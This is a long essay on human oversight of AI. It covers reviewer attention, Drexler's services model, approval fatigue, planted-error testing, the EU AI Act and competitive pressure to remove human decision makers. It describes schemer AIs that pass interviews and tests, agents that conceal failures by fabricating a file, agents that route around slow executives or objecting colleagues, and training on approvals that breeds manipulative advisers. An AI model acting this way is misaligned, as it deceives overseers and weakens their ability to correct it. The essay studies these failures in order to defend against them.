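Choosing one of four plans conveys little information, at most two bits. The council gives far more direction when it sets the goal and the limits. After that, the outcome depends heavily on which four plans the council sees and whether the forecasts that come with them are right.

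### How far attention stretches

Suppose the AI systems in the programme take 12,000 actions an hour and escalate one in a thousand to a person. That makes 12 reviews an hour. At five minutes each, they take up one person's entire hour. In general,

reviewers needed = (actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review) / 60

| Share escalated | Reviews per hour | Reviewers needed at five minutes each | Time per review with one reviewer |
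|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 120 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 10% | 1,200 | 100 | 3 seconds |

Escalating more cases after a harmful action slips through can make oversight worse, because reviewers have less time for each case. Suppose the AI supervisors escalate 80 per cent of harmful actions and a reviewer with five minutes per case recognises 90 per cent of those, so that 72 per cent are stopped. If the supervisors then escalate ten times as many cases, including 95 per cent of harmful actions, the reviewer has only 30 seconds for each and might recognise only 40 per cent of the harmful ones. The share stopped would fall to 38 per cent. The recognition rates are invented, but any programme with a fixed number of reviewers faces the same trade-off.

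If the AI systems become ten times faster and the programme hires no more people, the share of actions that the supervisors can escalate to a person falls to one in 10,000. An AI system decides that the other 9,999 don't need human review.

AI can also save reviewers' attention. Drexler's rule of escalating whatever people would want to be asked about spares them trivial cases. Drexler adds that developers can collect people's advice from every copy of a system and train all the copies on it. If the council rules once on whether a trial may enrol children, no other part of the programme has to ask again. This saves a lot of attention when questions recur, but a hasty ruling would also spread to every copy.

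### Why judging may be easier than doing

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 by trying prime numbers in order will fail 23 times before reaching 89, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes a single multiplication. If the council's decisions were like this, it could supervise systems far more capable than its members.

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a world where humans control superintelligent AI, relies on this difference. Its main character, Alice, runs an AI company whose research she cannot follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night working out how to explain the research so that she can make the decisions that matter. The essay compares her to an ordinary consumer, who could not build any of the products in their house but can usually tell when one stops working.

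It also describes a comic sketch in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The clients fail because they argue about the lines and hardly mention what they want them for. Alice should instead ask about effects she understands, such as who will be better or worse off, and leave the method to the AI. If she cannot judge even the effects, the essay advises working with the AI to break the problem up differently until she can.

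The comparison with consumers works for failures that are quick and visible, such as a kettle that does not boil. But if a drug damages the heart after ten years, the council has to decide on it long before the damage appears. Its members would be relying on a forecast, so they need some reason to think that the system making it is trying to inform them.

### Advice that does not aim to persuade

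Drexler's rule of scoring each plan as if the client had already adopted it is meant to supply that reason. In symbols, let *p*(*m*) be the chance that the client accepts a plan after reading the message *m*, and *V*(*x*) the value of the plan *x* if the client carries it out. Doing nothing counts as zero. Developers who reward an adviser for results train it to maximise

*p*(*m*) × *V*(*x*)

which a more seductive message can raise. Under Drexler's rule, the adviser maximises only

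*V*(*x*)

The message has dropped out, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding a risk.

The adviser also gains nothing by disclosing one. Drexler expects that the forecasts' accuracy would then depend only on the adviser's competence, since no conflicting aim would distort them. That is reasonable if developers separately reward accurate forecasts, but the formula itself does not reward accuracy.

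Plans that nobody adopts have no results to score, so developers might score an adviser on the average result of the plans that clients did adopt. Suppose a plan is worth 8 in well-equipped hospitals and 2 in an equal number of poorly equipped ones. If every hospital adopts it, the average is 5. An adviser that frightens the poorly equipped hospitals away gets an average of 8, though those hospitals lose a plan that would have helped them. This scoring method therefore rewards manipulation again, this time to discourage acceptance. To prevent this, developers would have to estimate the value of rejected plans too, probably in simulation, and the simulator's accuracy would limit the quality of the advice.

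Drexler would also have advisers offer several options and leave the trade-offs to people. An adviser drops a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose plan A takes 12 months, costs £40 million and seriously harms 2 per cent of patients, while plan B takes 18 months, costs £30 million and seriously harms 1 per cent. Neither plan is better in every respect, so the adviser shows the council both, and nobody has to tell the machine how many months of delay one patient's safety is worth. The adviser drops plan C, which takes 20 months, costs £45 million and seriously harms 2 per cent, because plan B is better in every respect.

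This division of labour is attractive, but many plans can pass the test. If 40 pass and the council has time to consider only three, whoever picks those three makes much of the decision. An adviser could leave out every slow, cautious plan without saying anything false. The council can guard against this if it thinks to ask for plans of a particular type.

Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and quickly choose one by instinct. This does no great harm if the options really are excellent. But choosing this way doesn't test whether they are, so the safety of the decision depends entirely on the systems that wrote the menu.

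### The child who inherits a company

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* quotes AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy for a decision maker who is much less capable than the candidates for a job. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has no trusted adult to ask and cannot see references, so must rely on interviews or work trials that a child can devise. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will keep the child happy for now even if this does lasting damage, or "schemers", who want the fortune.

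The saint, the sycophant and the schemer may all give the same interview, because the schemer knows what a saint would say and the sycophant says whatever the child likes best. More interviews would not help much, because they test how well the applicants appear to behave. The blog compares this to professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on drugs because he hid his drug use in an unusually sophisticated way.

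The analogy counts most heavily against a plan to hand everything to one unified agent. A hierarchy lets the child hire many people for small jobs, keep the chequebook and dismiss anyone at any time. Cold Takes also suggests having the applicants criticise one another, so that the child only has to check simple facts. If one applicant claims that another was bankrupt last year, a child can look it up. This works only if at least one applicant is willing to expose the others and the dispute can be settled by something a child can check. Competing AI critics help a council in the same way, under the same two conditions.

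In *What Success Might Look Like*, a human character named Charlie questions important AI systems about what they are doing. According to the essay, he would never catch a system that meant to deceive him, so that task falls to other AI systems. Charlie's job is to keep the systems in contact with human approval, which they have learned to want. The essay also assumes that researchers have already solved the technical side of alignment. Its portrayal of Alice in charge of a superintelligence therefore shows oversight added to trustworthy AI, and does not support the idea that oversight could replace it.

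### Telling real solutions from false ones

Soares has a similar worry about officials who must decide which AI projects may go ahead. One developer will point out that its model rarely says anything offensive. Another will report that its tests show the model cannot yet deceive people. Others will promise to have a large bureaucracy of AI systems solve alignment, or to arrange the incentives so that if one AI system plans a betrayal, another will expose it. Soares expects that, without a mature science of how these systems think, officials will be unable to tell which of these claims is sound. They will also find it hard to keep refusing everyone, particularly when the people who want to go ahead have money and status.

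He says the job would be manageable if several research teams understood existing models well enough to write parts of them by hand and predict their strange failures. Each team would also need its own theory of what happens as models grow. Officials could then follow the scientists' consensus without mastering the theories themselves.

Soares considers passing a test weaker evidence because a test differs from real power in a crucial way. A town might let a man called Bob play dictator for a month to see whether he abuses the role. Bob knows that his neighbours can still throw him out, so his good behaviour that month is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

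This objection applies much more to some of the council's decisions than to others. In medicine, people who could never have invented a drug can use a randomised trial to find out whether it works, and regulators have relied on such trials for decades. No comparable method exists for deciding whether an AI coordinator can be trusted with a larger budget, which is also a meta-level decision that hierarchical oversight reserves for people. Soares's list of claims that officials cannot assess includes the AI bureaucracy itself, so a council judging whether its own hierarchy is safe is in the position he describes.

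### Values in unfamiliar territory

Even perfect information might not be enough for a human decision maker to judge well. Machine-learning systems often misjudge situations unlike those in their training data, and an adversary can construct inputs that fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. If human values do have such problems, AI systems that sincerely try to help could corrupt them by accident.

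Suppose one of the council's options is a drug that cures leukaemia but also leaves patients permanently content with whatever happens to them. The members might know every medical fact about the drug and still be unsure whether it helps or harms patients, because they learned their values in a world without such drugs. Their decision could depend on whether an adviser describes the drug's effect as relief from anxiety or as a loss of concern for one's own life, even if the adviser doesn't intend to persuade them.

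It is also hard to say which part of human judgement is reliable. Careful reflection exposes prejudice, but people have reasoned their way to atrocities that a feeling of horror would have prevented. Giving the council more time to think is usually a good idea, but not a complete safeguard.

In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Dai was disappointed that the report, at more than 200 pages, had only three short paragraphs on these "human safety problems". The report treats the danger from people mainly as a question of how they might choose to use AI. Dai would instead ask how to design the combination of people and AI to minimize total risk.

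Shah replied that the services model made him more optimistic about such problems. Developers could build services to estimate how disruptive a new technology would be, to point out where human values are unclear, to warn when a plan closes off later options, and to look for people's blind spots. Dai asked how anyone would build the first of these, since there are few historical examples to learn from and a narrow system would easily miss what is new about a new technology. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many of the risky technologies that the reasoner was supposed to warn about.

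Shah said he could not really explain how to build such services, and agreed with the rest of the argument. He compared the services to Christiano's amplification, in which systems take on harder tasks as they learn to combine easier ones. Dai then restated the worry in those terms, saying that the services that protect human judgement may depend on many simpler services, so they would arrive late, and it would be hard to restrict access to the simpler ones in the meantime. Shah agreed and said he knew of nobody who disputed this.

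For the leukaemia council, this means that a system able to invent the contentment drug may exist well before one that can help its members think about it. The council could refuse the kinds of options it does not yet know how to judge, but it would first have to recognise them, and refusing them would give up some benefits.

### What supervising does to the supervisor

So far, the council's members have been assumed to be alert, skilled and eager to do the job well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually weakens these qualities.

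In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as automated systems do more. Operators are therefore least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over, even though these rare emergencies require the most skill.

Several habits of mind add to the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own view. When decisions become routine, people fall back on fast, automatic thinking and do not easily switch to slower analysis mid-task. A council that reads a recommendation before the evidence is exposed to all of these.

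Mitchell and colleagues review evidence from several fields, some of it more relevant to AI agents than the rest. In an observational study at several medical centres, Budzyń and colleagues found signs that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after working with AI. This is fairly relevant to oversight because these doctors' job is to spot abnormalities, but an observational study cannot rule out that other changes at the clinics caused the result. Kosmyna and colleagues found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their study is less relevant because writing with help is different from checking someone else's work.

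The closest match is research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu on experienced programmers who oversee coding agents. These programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and are usually harmless. They would have failed badly with the AI team's news program described earlier, which was documented as minimising misinformation but put the false stories at the top.

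Together, these findings are good evidence that skill and vigilance can decline, but much weaker evidence of how far or how fast they decline in people who supervise AI agents. Some of the evidence is users' own accounts of how tedious the work has become. Mitchell and colleagues call for more measurement in different workplaces. Their review does not report a study that follows reviewers for months and records what share of real errors they catch, which would be the most useful kind.

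They also consider whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the user has to keep in mind. They add that agents are gaining abilities faster than cognitive science can keep up. They seem right about the difficulty, but this does not show that people fail to adapt at all.

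### What approval rates show

AI agents often ask their users for permission before running a command or changing a file. After enough of these requests, users stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, called approval fatigue a core vulnerability when they responded to a US government consultation on agent security.

Anthropic's 2026 measurements of how people use its agents are more mixed. Compared with beginners, experienced users more often let the agent proceed without asking, but they also interrupt it more often. The agents pause to check with the user more often as tasks become more complex. Some users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This works better for a programmer who can see the code change on a screen than for a council that meets once a month.

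Approval rates are hard to interpret by themselves. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 out of 100 requests. If only two were harmful and the reviewer refused both, the oversight was perfect. If ten were harmful and the reviewer refused two requests at random, the oversight was nearly worthless. A company that reports only its users' approval rate therefore hasn't shown whether its agent is good or its users are careless.

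The more serious danger comes when developers treat approvals as a measure of success. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can develop without anyone intending it. Tired reviewers approve plans that read smoothly, developers count the approvals as good results, and training then produces agents that write more confident summaries with fewer awkward details. Reviewers then have even less to catch their attention, so they approve faster.

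In terms of Drexler's formula, training on approvals rewards *p*(*m*). Developers may train a manipulative adviser without meaning to, because a click on "approve" is easier to record than the true value of a plan. Other research that Mitchell and colleagues cite suggests that users would not complain. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Guo and colleagues found that agents sometimes conceal their failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain. An agent that learned which claims its reviewer never checks could do this with little risk of being caught.

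### Remedies

Most proposals start by giving people fewer, better-chosen decisions. Under Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, organisations should set checkpoints that require human approval, covering high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and user-defined limits. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The leukaemia council could leave incubator temperatures to the machines, review laboratory plans in weekly batches, and insist on a full discussion before anyone gives a patient a drug.

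Some frameworks would relax approval requirements as an agent builds up a good record. This is sensible for mistakes that are common and do little harm, but a good record is weaker evidence about rare mistakes than people tend to think. If an agent completes 1,000 similar, independent actions without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. At 12,000 actions an hour, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 36 failures an hour. For an irreversible action, the severity of the worst outcome is a better guide to whether approval is needed than the agent's record.

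For the decisions that remain, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which guards against anchoring and leaves a record. At important moments, the software could prompt reviewers to say what evidence would change their minds, or present several options instead of one to accept or reject. Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI, but that users may like the systems less.

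Friction uses up the attention it is meant to improve. If writing down a view adds three minutes to a five-minute review, 12 reviews take 96 minutes instead of 60. If each reviewer also rests for ten minutes in every hour, a job that one person could just manage now needs two. Doubling the number of reviewers is a modest expense for a cancer programme, but it gives a company with thousands of agents a lasting reason to skip the written step or remove the reviewer.

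Other measures protect the reviewers over months and years. Organisations can move people between tasks and share long or high-stakes jobs among several people, so that nobody supervises for too long. They can also have experts regularly do the underlying work without AI. An oncologist on the council who still designs an occasional trial by hand is more likely to notice when a proposed one is missing something. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate oversight from profit, since a reviewer who gains when the plan goes ahead has a reason not to examine it closely.

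Planted errors are the most informative of their suggestions, because they measure how well a reviewer detects faults, which approval rates cannot. An organisation inserts known faults into the agent's work and counts how many the reviewer finds. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If reviewers on the leukaemia programme catch 18 of 20 planted faults in January and 11 of 20 in June, the council knows that something has gone wrong, even if the approval rate has not changed. It can then call a break or arrange retraining.

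People can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, so a good score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch the novel deceptions that worry Cotra and Soares. The monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and reviewers may learn to look for little besides the planted faults. Still, an organisation that plants errors finds out whether its human check works on ordinary failures, which many organisations that rely on such a check don't know.

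### The legal duty to oversee

Laws that require human oversight usually assume that a person in the right position can provide it. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, criticised such rules for government algorithms. Mitchell and colleagues draw on his work when they warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. An ineffective overseer can even make matters worse, because the public may accept a risky system in the mistaken belief that the overseer makes it safe.

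The best-known duty of this kind is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Act also expects them to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness does little to solve the lack of time when a reviewer has only 30 seconds per case.

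In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find two main weaknesses in the Act's oversight duty. The duty falls mostly on the provider, which must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign competent people with suitable training and authority, follow the instructions and monitor the system. According to the paper, however, the Act does not clearly oblige it to carry out the measures that the provider specified. A hospital could therefore buy a system designed for careful review and then give the reviewer more cases than anyone could review carefully.

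Article 14 also assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this for agents that work very fast or in groups. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and none exists once an agent has sent patients' records to the wrong people.

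The duty may not apply to many agents, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40 per cent did not fall clearly into any risk category. The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some types and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, companies will largely decide for themselves how much time and skill to put into approvals.

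## Whether competition removes the human decision maker

A company that reviews its AI agents' work carefully will move more slowly than one that does not. The safety case depends on people keeping the top role anyway. Drexler makes the fullest argument that they will, forecasting what leaders will want as much as what AI can do.

### Drexler's argument for human control of strategy

Drexler accepts that AI systems will take over fast tactical decisions, but expects people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed. He thinks events that require an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, particularly once leaders have excellent AI advice.

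He argues that leaders need not give up quality either, since they can choose among excellent options from the same AI systems and can decide ahead of time. In March the leukaemia council could approve a plan under which an AI supervisor halts recruitment as soon as more than 3 per cent of patients show heart damage. If that happens in July, the supervisor carries out the council's decision within minutes, without asking anyone. Adopting a long-term strategy does not commit the council to it for long, so it can still revise the plan in April.

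Drexler's last claim is that each further decision leaders hand over to AI systems brings more risk and less benefit, unless the leaders are highly confident that the systems will consistently choose as people would want. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forcibly removes them, perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them.

The condition about confidence weakens the forecast over time. Every year of good advice makes leaders more confident in the system, whether or not it deserves their confidence. If it does, handing over more decisions may do little harm, but then the human role was not what made the system safe. The danger is that confidence grows faster than trustworthiness, which could easily happen because a long record of good ordinary decisions is weak evidence of how well the system will make rare and important ones.

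### When a person is the slowest step

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will remove people from far more than tactical decisions. A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to a person, as Google Maps does, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools because people slow tools down and because agents learn better.

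The point about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes with several steps. As engineers speed up some steps, the remaining ones take up more of the total time. If *h* is the share of the time that a process spends waiting for a person, removing the person makes it faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *h*)

Suppose the leukaemia council takes two days to choose between plans.

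| Time for all other work | Share spent waiting for the council | Gain in speed from removing the council |
|---|---|---|
| 98 days | 2% | 1.02 times |
| 8 days | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 1 day | 67% | 3 times |

The council takes two days in both the first row and the last. Better AI has shortened the rest of the work, so those two days now make up a larger share of each project, and a rival without a council would finish three projects for every one finished with it.

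By the same arithmetic, human decision makers are fairly safe in work that physical processes make slow. If a trial must follow its patients for two years, a two-day decision takes up about 0.3 per cent of the time, however fast the AI systems think. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on human decisions in work done entirely on computers, such as trading, software and AI research.

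Gwern's chess example is harder for Drexler to answer, because it concerns the quality of decisions. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a program. Through the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among the moves the programs suggested, which is very close to the role Drexler gives to strategists. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

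Chess has a fixed goal, so no person has to decide what counts as a good result. The leukaemia council has to decide how many months of delay a patient's safety is worth, and better planning cannot settle that question. Still, one reader who found much of Drexler's report convincing doubted that the need for such judgements would protect the human role for long. The reader argued that people who check each decision against human values will also make mistakes, which will create pressure to replace them with a system that seems to share those values. In chess, the partnership between people and computers worked well for about a decade. The reader concluded that Drexler's arrangement gives people extra time, perhaps as little as a few months, before developers build AI with much broader goals.

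Gwern's other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question learns more from the same effort than one that learns only from what it is given. An agent can also match any tool by declining to act, provided it has learned when acting does not help. One counter-argument is that large models get most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and that developers add the capacity to act afterwards. This is a reasonable account of where the ability comes from, but it is not a reason to omit the capacity to act.

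### Acting alone and wanting more

Gwern and Drexler disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by an agent. Gwern means a system that acts without human approval, while Drexler worries about systems whose goals cover many domains and extend far into the future. A trading program can trade without human approval and still have a narrow task, which makes it an agent only in Gwern's sense. Its developers can finish all its training and make the strategic choices before they switch it on, so that it only has to calculate the next number it outputs. A separate process that involves people can produce next month's version.

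Pressure for speed therefore removes approvals more readily than it removes limits on the task. Those limits disappear when customers want to hand over a whole problem. Gwern thinks customers do want this, and writes that investors want "a money pump spitting cash at us", not excellent advice on which stock to buy. The reader who defended Drexler replied that a cautious investor would not let a near-human AI system choose the scheme, because it might pick one that pays well until it collapses, as Bernard Madoff's fund did. The reader admitted that a less experienced investor might take the risk.

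People also tend to delegate more broadly because their attention is limited. The founder of a pizza company can give exact instructions to a few hundred employees. With thousands, the founder has to give them goals, such as balancing taste against health, and trust them to work out the rest. Someone who wants a stake in many industries stops managing and rewards whichever companies promise the most future profit. That owner has delegated a broad, long-term goal, the kind of goal Drexler wants to avoid giving AI systems.

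Asking an AI for a good plan can also remove the human decision maker. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, points out that a planning tool should make the best use of its owner's resources, including the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge of carrying it out. A council could refuse, but it would be rejecting the plan its AI adviser ranked highest.

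In any case, developers are building agents deliberately. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says they do so because it makes business sense and users want agents. It also argues that engineers can't keep a system docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to make AI systems more driven. Drexler does not deny any of this. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

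### An executive with nothing to add

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo applies the argument to chief executives, saying that a company has no reason to employ one who cannot improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. He expects the specialised systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats from AI.

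Executives can be useful for reasons other than the one Ngo assumes, which is that they make better decisions than anyone else could. *Revised rules of engineering leadership*, an engineering executive's account of a year of working with AI, describes a company that went from about six software releases a week to between 200 and 400 while its engineering staff doubled. The executive now makes decisions constantly, because in many cases nobody else can settle a disagreement between teams. He does not think executives are better decision makers, but their decisions are useful because other people honour them.

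This is one executive's view of his own job, but good advice cannot replace the authority to settle disputes. An AI system could settle them just as quickly only if everyone agreed to be bound by its rulings. Laws that hold directors responsible for a company are another reason to keep a person in the post. Neither reason ensures that the person thinks hard, and someone who must decide constantly to keep up the pace is likely to fall into the habits that weaken human review.

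Some business writers already recommend removing people from decisions. In *No One Works Here*, which MIT Sloan excerpted, Cheek argues for doing this intentionally when machines can decide better and faster. The book offers advice and doesn't measure what companies do. If following the advice raises profits, however, the wishes of senior people may matter less than Drexler expects. He imagines that someone would have to force them out, but competition can do so without anyone giving the order, since a company that keeps its human chief executive can lose its customers to one that has none.

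### A slow executive above a fast organisation

Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy assumes that strategic situations change slowly enough for people to think about them. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) questions this assumption with the story of a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. If a council in that position met monthly, the organisation would do more than four years of work between meetings. The figure would be ten months at the low end of Amodei's range and more than eight years at the high end.

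In the summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, the company in the story finds well-meaning ways to "route around" an executive who is hardly ever available, and takes on more and more authority so that it can work without waiting. Clark calls the analogy "quite persuasive". Agents in the AI consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied did something similar on a small scale when they stopped emailing colleagues who refused to help, although they were avoiding objections rather than delays.

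Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow executive could keep the right to override the system and shut it down for a long time, but would stop understanding it much earlier. Without that understanding, the executive would not know when to use either right.

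Aguirre argues that human control would be impossible or meaningless even with perfect alignment, because humans and AI would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought. The analogy does not support a claim this strong. The executive in the story seems to face the company alone, whereas Drexler's decision makers have strategies approved in advance and AI supervisors that work as fast as everything else. A slow executive could still set the company's direction if the supervisors were faithful, and thinking faster would help only a little if they were not. The story is therefore a strong argument against relying on human attention alone, but a weaker one against a hierarchy with trustworthy AI supervisors.

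Aguirre does allow for one technical route to a controlled superintelligence, in which developers build formally verified systems with extreme care and expand the systems' abilities gradually. This route resembles davidad's original plan. Aguirre thinks the route would require a near-complete reversal of how companies now work.

Checks can slow an organisation down even when few people are involved. RISE, a Swedish research institute, describes an experiment in which a team of AI agents worked on a large software product for two weeks with minimal human involvement. When every intermediate result had to pass a perfect check before the next step, the agents became cautious and got stuck in loops. They began to make progress once they were allowed to produce imperfect work. RISE concludes that people need signals good enough to act on, not access to every detail. That is sensible for software,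 where someone can usually repair a mistake later. The experiment also shows that pressure to loosen checks can come from the work itself as well as from impatient companies.

### Research on AI from outside the loop

AI research is the hardest test of the premise, because almost all of it happens on computers and its results speed up the next round of research. Drexler argues, as he does for his services model, that people can guide and monitor the research without carrying out any of its steps. For example, they might judge how well new components perform in applications, or monitor the flow of information and the use of resources. Neither job delays the next experiment, so removing the people who do it would not make a company's research faster.

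Drexler's argument leaves out how long monitoring takes. Suppose each round of research takes a week and a proper safety review of its results takes a month. By the time reviewers find a flaw in one round, three or four more have built on it. The company can discard that work, or it can wait for each review before continuing, in which case monitoring has become a step in the process after all. The safety of fast research depends largely on what monitors look for and how they intervene, but Drexler leaves those questions to people with experience of the systems.

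How close research is to running without people depends on which part of it is measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. It used eight open-ended problems typical of AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one throughout, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single advanced chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared every model with the best human attempt at each problem.

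The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it would have matched the expert's 40-hour result after about 17 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the best models' score has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has grown much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

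These figures weaken the hope that people will keep the job of choosing experiments because they are better at it. They are less decisive about strategy, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems. The test therefore leaves out the choice of what is worth studying, which in a hierarchy is a meta-level decision. The test also supplied a clear measure of success. When the researchers withheld that measure on four of the problems, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The experts did not try this harder version, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

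None of 540 submissions by the models contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. A clearer sign of a human advantage is that the strongest experts measured how much a result varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

Ngo's argument depends on whether a person who sees the model's proposals can improve on them. *TasteVal* did not test this. Its experts could not use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results, so it compared people with AI. A laboratory has a reason to keep people if they improve the model's choices, but if they make those choices worse, as human players did in the later years of advanced chess, it has a reason to remove them even if they cost nothing.

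Evidence on broader judgement is more favourable to people. Anthropic had researchers score AI-written proposals for safety research, then tested whether models could tell which proposals the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right about 60 per cent of the time and people about 77 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The test measures agreement with today's researchers, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed.

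In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR was testing Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. People therefore still seem to contribute something, mostly where success is hard to define.

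Outsiders have trouble seeing how much competition removes human decision makers. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Competition makes monitoring necessary, but it also gives companies a reason to hide the evidence that monitors see. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the matter.

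### Keeping the post and losing the influence

Even if every organisation kept a person at the top, people in general might lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends Kulveit's point about companies and states to society as a whole. Economies serve people partly because they need workers and customers. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture reflects human concerns because people create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to people.

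People normally use one of these institutions to correct another. When companies treat workers badly, for example, voters can demand new laws. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this remedy will weaken as all the institutions change together. Companies that run on AI would have more money to influence governments, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue would have less reason to restrain them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a later commentary, describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily grant AI systems more and more power, and presents this as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment.

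AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records the important objection that people do not generally lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions for them. Satellite-navigation programs, for example, have not made people less powerful by planning routes better than they do. But each of these programs replaced a single skill, and people still had plenty of other work that their employers and governments needed. The objection is strong if AI only adds a few more such programs, but weaker if AI does nearly all productive work.

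Others accept that people would lose relative power but doubt that this must be bad. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, yet many aristocrats lived well afterwards, and most other people gained. The comparison is more encouraging about wealth than about safety, because aristocrats lost power to other humans, who had similar needs and with whom they could still bargain.

The main lesson for hierarchical oversight is that Drexler's premise covers very few people. Senior decision makers could all keep their authority, as he predicts, while everybody else loses the influence that comes from being needed. A leukaemia council whose members answer to patients is a different safeguard from one whose members answer only to the owners of the AI systems, though both would have the same place on an organisation chart.

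### Agreements to slow down or keep control

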